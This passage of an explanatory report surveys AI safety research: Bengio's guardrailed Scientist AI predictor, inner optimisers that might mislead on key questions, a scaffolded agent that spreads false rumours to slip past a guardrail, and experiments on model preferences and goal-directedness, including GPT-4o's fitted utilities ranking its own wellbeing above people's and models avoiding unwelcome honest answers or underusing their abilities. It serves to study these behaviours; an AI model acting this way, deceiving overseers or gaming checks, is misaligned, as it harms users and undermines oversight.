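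Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, based on swapping future outcomes that the initial beliefs treat as interchangeable. They illustrate the definition with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of going up between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. Up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 70% at −3 has to announce 30% at +3. A predictor steering the number towards +5 would announce more than 50% at both points, so the definition rules it out. A predictor could still satisfy the definition while steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

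A bank's failure isn't an obvious mirror image of its survival, so the mathematical definition offers less protection in that case. The plain rule against rewarding consequences removes the incentive there. Bengio and colleagues say the exact relationship between the rule and the definition still needs work.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how much the release would raise the risk of some harm that people have specified. It measures this in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

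Added risk = log-odds of harm if the answer is released − log-odds of harm if it is withheld

If the added risk reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the specified harm is the bank's failure and the threshold is 0.5. Announcing 5% adds no risk, announcing 60% adds 3.35, and announcing 99% adds 7.54, so the system would release only the 5% forecast.

But small risks can add up. If a hundred answers each added 0.05, all of them would pass the guardrail, but together they could raise a 1% risk to 60%. The safety argument therefore requires the total risk to stay acceptable over the whole period of use, even when the predictor matches its target perfectly. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have to check or assume this for each harm and each way of using the system. The guardrail also treats silence as the safe choice, which it may not be if a doctor is waiting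 for the answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Training only approaches its target, so the main theorem is about the imperfect predictors it produces along the way. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the risk of the specified harm above an acceptable limit. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the target by the training score. They then prove that, at every stage of training:

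Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the network's settings are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the probability, which is the average of those shares across all the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

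The theorem is useful only if C × R is small, and Bengio and colleagues give several assumptions in support of this and of the wider safety argument:

- The harm takes coordination. A single ordinary mistake can't cause it, so the predictor has to make many errors that fit together, or very large ones.
- Coordinated errors are rare. Among predictors with similar training scores, very few make the particular errors that would lead to the harm.
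- Training doesn't favour those errors. Nothing rewards the predictor for causing harm, so any such tendency would have to be an accident.
- The target is safe. A predictor that matched the target exactly would keep the total risk acceptable when used with the guardrail.
- The inputs are neutral. Nobody has chosen the initial beliefs or the data in order to steer people towards harm.

The limit on danger also depends on what the data reveal. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that labels it harmless doesn't count as dangerous, even if the chemical kills many people.

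Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail that approves a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, making 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is tiny only because they calculated it as if the errors were independent. Suppose 1% of predictors fail to recognise that constant flattery can harm lonely people. That one blind spot could produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share would then be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie where predictors can vary easily without changing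 their training score.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous predictor as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem doesn't give a number for that chance, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Someone who doubts that C is small can still rely on a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches its target, so it eventually becomes safe if the target is safe. But that result doesn't establish whether the predictor is safe before then, and every real predictor stops short of the limit.

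### Goals that nobody rewarded

Training might produce goals even if it never rewards them. To predict a chess player's moves, for example, a network may have to work out which moves are good, and so learn to plan. The worry is that a planning process inside the network could start to choose the network's own answers. AI safety researchers call such a process an inner optimiser.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful inner optimiser would have to either appear in the system's explanations of its answers, where people could find it, or produce a coordinated pattern of errors. Such a pattern would worsen the training score, and they have already argued that it is rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

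However, misleading answers may lower the training score only slightly, because a network could answer a billion ordinary questions honestly and mislead people on fifty that matter. The design therefore requires training to give significant weight to the questions used in the guardrail, but developers then have to know roughly what those questions are.

The theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly favour dangerous inner optimisers, so it can't settle whether training does favour them. If pursuing goals were an efficient way for a network to predict well, training might favour networks that do so, even though nobody rewarded them for the consequences of their predictions. We would need experiments to find out whether this happens.

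People might also fail to extract information the network has learned, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it puts the reasoning into words, and the probabilities of those statements affect the final answer. A false explanation should therefore be inconsistent with the predictor's other probabilities and worsen its score. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may still contain beliefs that it never expresses in words.

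### Asking which action would work

Like a tool, a predictor becomes part of an agent once something acts on its output. A short program could list some actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat the process with the result. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any agency to be in the scaffold, the program around the predictor, where people can read the goal and the guardrail can check each action, but they leave the safety of such agents to later work.

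Suppose the program's goal is to keep the bank open. Publishing its full accounts has a 70% chance of working, and spreading false rumours about a rival has an 85% chance. An honest predictor gives both figures, so the program spreads the rumours. If the specified harm is the bank's failure, the guardrail won't block the rumours, because they make that failure less likely. For the guardrail to block them, someone would have had to specify harm to the rival as well.

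Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI do what people intend. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their predictor, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But the program that keeps the bank open searches through possible actions, and the more it considers, the more likely it is to find one that achieves the goal and gets past the guardrail.

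A person could instead ask the predictor which plan would save the bank. Since the predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, someone has to propose the plans first. If an AI agent proposes them, that agent may have goals of its own, and safety again depends on the guardrail. If people propose the plans and choose between them, the predictor is much like Karnofsky's tool AI and has the same difficulty with long plans. Accurate answers could also help people who want to cause harm, and the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

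Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools applies to predictors too. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run code and pass what it finds to the predictor. However, training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the incentive the design is meant to remove. If AI needs that kind of training to reach the highest levels of ability, Scientist AI will be at a disadvantage.

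### From requirements to a trained predictor

Bengio and colleagues don't report a trained system. They describe what the program that turns text into records must do, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it, and they leave experiments to future work.

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said that it would first demonstrate the method using open-source models, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. He thinks scale is essential because a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By January 2026 he was very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, according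 to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

Starting from an existing language model would be much cheaper than training one from scratch, but such a model has already learned by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues therefore specify that the predictor should not start from one, although they think experiments that do so could still provide useful evidence. For example, researchers could check whether the model gives suitably different answers to "the company said the drug is safe" and "the drug is safe", and whether its answers stay the same when the statements are translated. Good results would suggest that the model can separate claims from facts, but they would be weaker evidence about the safety bound, which would have to account for whatever the model had already learned.

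Researchers could also test the bound by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Sampling untrained networks wouldn't help much, because people would want to use accurate predictors, and a network with random settings almost never predicts well.

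## Experiments on whether models' choices are consistent

The argument about AI includes a forecast that capable systems will lose their inconsistent preferences. Since 2025, researchers have been testing this on language models by giving them thousands of choices between pairs of options. The results can look contradictory, partly because people use "coherent" to mean different things. It can mean that a model's answers fit a single ranking of outcomes, that this ranking stays the same when the model's task changes (from answering a survey to writing a news article, for example), or that the ranking affects how the model behaves when nobody is asking about its preferences. A model could easily have one of these properties without the others. All three differ from error-incoherence, which concerns whether a model's mistakes vary between runs.

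### Fitting a utility function to choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models favour whichever comes first. They couldn't ask about all 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those where the model's preference was still unclear.

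A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the method treats an outcome's utility as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.0, the kayak has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5. The square root is then 1, so the predicted chance that the model picks the fall in poverty is Φ(0.6), or 73%. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted chances best match the model's answers. The researchers then test the fitted utilities on choices they left out of the fitting. If the model usually picks the outcome with the higher average there too, one utility function describes its choices well.

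The estimated gap between two options' utilities depends on how consistently the model chooses one over the other. If it picks a cure for Alzheimer's over a kayak every time, the data show that the gap is large but not how large.

Forcing a choice also hides one kind of incompleteness. When a model answers "A" regardless of the order of the options, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which Mazeika and colleagues count as indifference. They have some evidence for this, since the averaging makes the utility functions fit much better. But a chooser who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album might also produce 50%. To tell the two apart, someone would have to add a dollar to the egg and check whether the chooser now prefers it, as an indifferent chooser would.

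### What "Utility Engineering" found

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 23 models, though an appendix lists 33. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately. Tossing a coin for every pair of options would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of them.

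They tested expected utility more directly with lotteries. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.8 and getting nothing has 0.2. A lottery with an even chance of each should come out at 0.5 when the model compares it with other outcomes. The average error in such tests shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to work out the chances itself, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, which could happen through several candidates. This result is more impressive than it may seem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utilities by a chooser's attitude to gambles, whereas this method measures them by how often the model's choice between two outcomes changes, and the two scales don't have to agree mathematically.

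Other tests gave similar results. Larger models tended to value a situation by its likely outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, which shows that the models contain this information but not that they use it to make decisions.

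Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggested that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the model's answers may deny favouring any nationality when it is asked directly. They found that translation, typing errors and different option labels made little difference to the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent with scale. They use "coherent" to mean complete and transitive, which covers only two of the four axioms.

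### Choices under risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. For example, a model might choose between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Buchanan and Foster checked six axioms:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the options on the menu.
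- Reflexivity: the same investment has the same value to the model wherever it appears on the menu.
- Monotonicity: the model rejects an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than another.
- Transitivity: the model's choices don't go round in a cycle.
- Continuity: small changes in return or risk don't cause sudden jumps in how strongly the model prefers an option.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two.

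The models did almost perfectly on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity. They did worst on reflexivity and on irrelevant alternatives. For example, if a model picks the safer of two investments three times as often as the riskier one, adding a third that is worse than the safe one in every way should not change that ratio. In the experiments, such ratios often changed. Buchanan and Foster note that these changes affect the strength of a model's preferences much more than their order, so they affect its actual choices mainly when it is close to indifferent.

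Despite its name, this last axiom is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which people violate in the Allais choices. A model could pass all six tests and still choose as Allais's subjects did.

All twelve models were averse to risk, which expected utility allows, but to different degrees. Models from different companies can therefore choose quite different portfolios from the same menu. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a risk attitude they had picked in advance, and its choices then closely matched the target. So a model's attitude to risk may depend on how its developers train it, and capable systems needn't all converge on the same one.

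### One ordering or several

Fitting a utility function treats any remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were about opinions, on which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two were about facts, on the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

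Their test checks a condition that holds if every item has a fixed score and the same kind of random noise affects all of them. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, real models broke this condition far more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

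*Utility Engineering* uses a formula that lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so breaking the condition doesn't by itself refute the paper. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 24.5. The best outcome then beats the middle one 84% of the time but the worst one only 66% of the time. This breaks the condition even though the average utilities put the outcomes in a single order. A cycle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain away, because no choice of variances can produce it.

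Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent orderings and draws on one of them each time it answers. This can produce cycles in the same way as the earlier example of a company board, except that the "directors" are inside one model. Their formula is:

P(i over j) = Σ w(k) × [ a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) × L(s(i, k) − s(j, k)) ]

The sum runs over the orderings k. The model uses ordering k with probability w(k), and s(i, k) is the score of item i in that ordering. The model picks at random with probability a(k), and otherwise the function L turns the difference in scores into a probability.

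This formula usually predicted choices about new pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The number of orderings needed also varied a lot between models. On the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. But Gemma 4 needed about three for jokes, so it isn't simply a more consistent model.

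A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This presumably reflects confusion about Denver rather than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look much like multiple orderings, and that nobody has yet checked the orderings against what happens inside the models.

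### Improving an outcome by degrees

Someone who prefers one job to another should still prefer it if its salary goes up. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models for this kind of consistency. They started from outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. A ladder about press freedom, for example, might run from a ban on all criticism of the government to full legal protection for journalists. A model then compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

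If the model is consistent, each rung should beat a given unrelated outcome at least as often as the rung below. A ladder with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth rung instead wins 48% of the time, less than the fourth rung's 50%, the ladder fails for that comparison. Across 16 configurations of models, with and without time to reason before answering, the average pass rate was 59.5%.

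| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The models failed even though they understood the ladders, picking the better of two rungs about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Pass rates were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and highest for those about life and species. Pass rates didn't rise steadily with model size, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one both with and without reasoning.

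This test is demanding because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Seven win rates in random order, with no ties, would pass once in 5,040 times, so 59.5% is far above chance. Ajayi and colleagues also found that win rates rose reliably from the bottom of the ladder to the top in 77% of comparisons.

On the other hand, the test can be too easy, because a flat curve passes. Picking every rung over a nuclear war isn't a mistake, but it doesn't show that a model responds to the differences between rungs. This matters for Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate but also unusually flat curves, with a reliable rise in only 58% of comparisons when it could reason. Reasoning also made reliable rises less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every rung.

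### Changing the job

Companies rarely use a model just to ask which world it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put such questions inside ordinary writing tasks. Five models faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task, making more than 1.2 million choices in total.

In one experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, AI's resources and the models' own futures. The overall order hardly changed from one task to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least two of the tasks.

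These figures are compatible. Suppose a new task reverses the order within each group of five neighbouring outcomes and changes nothing else. Only 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs would switch direction, so the old ranking would still predict 92% of the model's choices, and the rank correlation would be 0.98. Yet 40 of the 50 outcomes would have moved. A utility function can fit very well because most pairs are easy, such as a nuclear war against a small debt, and still be unreliable for outcomes that are ranked close together.

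Some of the close calls matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do so for any region when it was writing a Reddit post or a news article, or when it had no task.

Exchange rates were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that valued one outcome at twice another in one task might value it at nearly five times the other in a different task. Ratios like these need a fixed zero point, because adding ten to every utility changes the ratios but no choices. Trhlik and colleagues set zero at "no change". Outcomes close to zero can then produce very large swings in the ratios, but the typical rate between money and a human life still varied by a factor of almost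 two. The figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life doesn't depend on the zero point, because it comes from calculating how many lives of each kind have equal utility. These ratios therefore aren't a direct test of that figure.

*Utility Engineering* had tested the effect of context by placing logs from software projects before the questions, and the utilities barely changed. But the logs had nothing to do with the choices, whereas here the model had to choose as part of the writing. In a separate experiment on rankings of countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests on one model, while rewording the question did so in 10%.

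The model's own preferences may never have changed, and it may only have been predicting what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read, as people also do. Trhlik and colleagues agree that their experiments can't distinguish this from a change in preferences. But if the model's choices depend on that prediction, a developer who tests it without a task won't know what it will choose in a real one.

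### From rankings to actions

A model can rank things consistently without preferring the ones it ranks higher. Three of the seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested ranked American cities by population in a way that fit a single ordering exactly or almost exactly, but nobody takes this to mean that the models want some cities to be larger than others. Similarly, a model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what people generally consider good. To find out whether a ranking works as a preference, researchers have to test whether it changes what the model does.

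In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions for seven models in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and public policies) before offering the models a reward. The functions predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and never less than 88.9%, so by this measure the models were highly consistent.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and to translate from Chinese into English. They told each model that its work was part of a competition, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. For instance, the sponsor might save the lives of people from a country the model favoured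 or from one it didn't. A panel of three language models judged the work without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

| What the prompt added | How often the judges preferred that work | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A favoured outcome instead of a disfavoured one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An appeal to work hard | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

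Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the models' own preferences made no detectable difference to quality. The models could do better when urged to work hard, and the judges could tell. The models also responded to what their success would pay for, at least when the cause was harmful enough.

One limit of this result is that in three of the four domains, both outcomes saved lives. A conscientious translator would work equally carefully for two charities, even if they liked one more. The interval also extends to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. Still, if a system puts the same effort into outcomes it ranks high and low, we can infer little from its ranking about what it will try to bring about.

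Preferences may have more influence when the action is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they picked. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative and of similar length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers presumably didn't set out to train either habit, and both could affect what users get. But these habits concern what the model does next and don't show that it has any aim for the world beyond the conversation.

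### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

None of these tests shows which decision theory a model follows, because the options don't depend on anyone's prediction of the model's choice. Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors tested this in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some of their questions have an undisputed answer, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model itself would do in cases where decision theorists disagree. Among the models they tested, more capable ones tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory. A model's attitude was fairly consistent across types of question, but attitudes varied a lot between models.

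There are simpler explanations for this pattern than convergence on a single theory. Models learn from text written by people, including much online discussion of Newcomb's problem, and a better model may just have absorbed more of it. A model's answers may also differ from its choices. It could recommend one box in conversation and still learn to take both when its developers train it on rewards, since ordinary reward learning can drift towards taking both boxes even when this earns less.

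### Whether capability brings consistency

The experiments suggest that many current models have a broad ranking of outcomes that one utility function describes well. The ranking stays roughly the same across tasks, though its details change. Researchers have found that it affects what models choose and recommend, but have not found that it affects how hard they work.

The forecast requires consistency to grow with capability, which is less clear. When models chose which questions to answer, Wang and colleagues found, as *Utility Engineering* had, that more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, and excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position weakened it slightly, to −0.60. For choices between professional work tasks, excluding such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer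 to include them because a cycle is inconsistent whatever causes it. That is a reasonable way to describe consistency, but a model that stops always picking the first option hasn't necessarily come closer to having goals.

The tests with ladders and writing tasks don't show the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the five models in the experiments on writing tasks, and its choices changed the most from one task to another, while the smallest model's changed the least. This may be because a more capable model detects more about its situation, including who will read its work. If so, greater capability could make a model's answers to bare questions more consistent while making its choices depend more on context.

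The models in these comparisons also differ in their data and training, not just in capability. A stronger test would follow one model through training and measure its cycles, its ladders and its response to rewards at each stage. It would be especially useful to know whether consistency rises when developers reward the model for completing long tasks, because according to the argument, that kind of pressure should remove inconsistencies that make the model do worse.

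## Experiments on how far models pursue goals

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still do little to bring any of them about, so some researchers measure the pursuit of goals directly. The simplest method is to give a model a task and see how well it does, but a poor result could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that it didn't use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing the two as a common fault in tests of what AI systems tend to do.

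### Using the abilities a model has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

The random score is the average result of choosing actions at random. The full-use score is what the model would average if it used all its relevant abilities. If random choices score 12, the model scores 15 and full use would score 17, its goal-directedness is (15 − 12) / (17 − 12) = 0.6. The formula compares the model only with its own best, so the result would be the same even if a perfect player could score 20. A weak model that does its best therefore has a goal-directedness of 1. A result above 1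 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The full-use score is hard to estimate, and Everitt and colleagues do it by testing the parts of a task separately. In their simplest task, the model has three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16.

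In a separate test, the model only has to state the height of one block. The researchers then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each, they add errors like those from the separate test to the true heights and stack the two blocks that look tallest. The average true height of these towers is the full-use score.

Another task gives the model the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A harder version also makes it build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaces its moves with random ones or inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

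In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

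More capable models weren't always more goal-directed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to specification, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The larger tasks were longer, but that didn't explain the drop in measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its score, which still fell far short of what it would have been if the model had fully used its abilities.

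The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, but they want it tested on hundreds of tasks that don't involve blocks.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a long task, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always seemed to understand this. The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but excluding them may make the smaller models look more goal-directed than they are, since a model that wanders off without finishing shows little sign of pursuing a goal.

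More importantly for the argument about AI, the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, for example, and it may sacrifice some accuracy to do so. A model that neglected its task to pursue an aim of its own would also get a low score. So a low score shows that a model isn't wholly devoted to what its user asked for, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals.

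### Looking inside a model

Behaviour can also mislead us about goals when someone acts sensibly on a false belief. A traveller who hurries to the wrong station still wants to catch the train. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied both what a model did and what they could read from its internal activity.

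One study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a whole maze, between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 cells, and had to reach a goal square by moving one cell at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had only learned to head right would have done worse in some of these versions.

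Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it could handle an instrumental goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

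This is a milder form of the mistake made by the agent that hoarded keys and ignored chests, and it counts a little against Thorstad's view that language models wouldn't make that kind of mistake. But the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of the runs without a door, so it hadn't replaced one goal with another. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

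They trained probes, small programs that predict some fact from the model's internal activity. Their better probe identified the contents of about 70% of the cells in a maze. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

The researchers then checked whether each move made sense on the decoded map, and on average 82.5% did. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

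That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. The model has only four possible moves, and in an open area two are often equally good, so many of its mistakes would match even a badly garbled map by chance. Its moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87%. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

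Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy on the next move was 42% before the model reasoned about the maze and 66% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. It was less accurate on longer sequences. At best, it predicted the first five moves all correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity apparently contains a rough plan, and the next step in that plan becomes clearer as the model reasons.

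A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had worked did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain other points. They regard the causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behaviour as unproven.

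### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model does something its makers didn't want, it may be aiming consistently at the wrong thing, or it may do something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the balance between the two with a standard formula from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. In this example, the target is 10 and the model answers the same question four times:

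| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 6, 6, 14 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Each answer is wrong by 4, so every row has the same squared error. But the answers in the top row are all wrong in the same direction, while those in the bottom row are right on average.

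Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They adapted the formula to each kind of answer. For the software repairs, for example, they recorded which tests the model's code passed on each attempt.

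The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty might explain this, since hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in attempts with reasoning above that question's median length than in those below it, although both groups were about equally accurate.

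*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern might come from the questions and not from the models. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. This explanation would weaken any theory about how the models work, but people who rely on a model for long tasks would still have to expect less predictable errors.

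Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as size increased, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the smaller networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different target.

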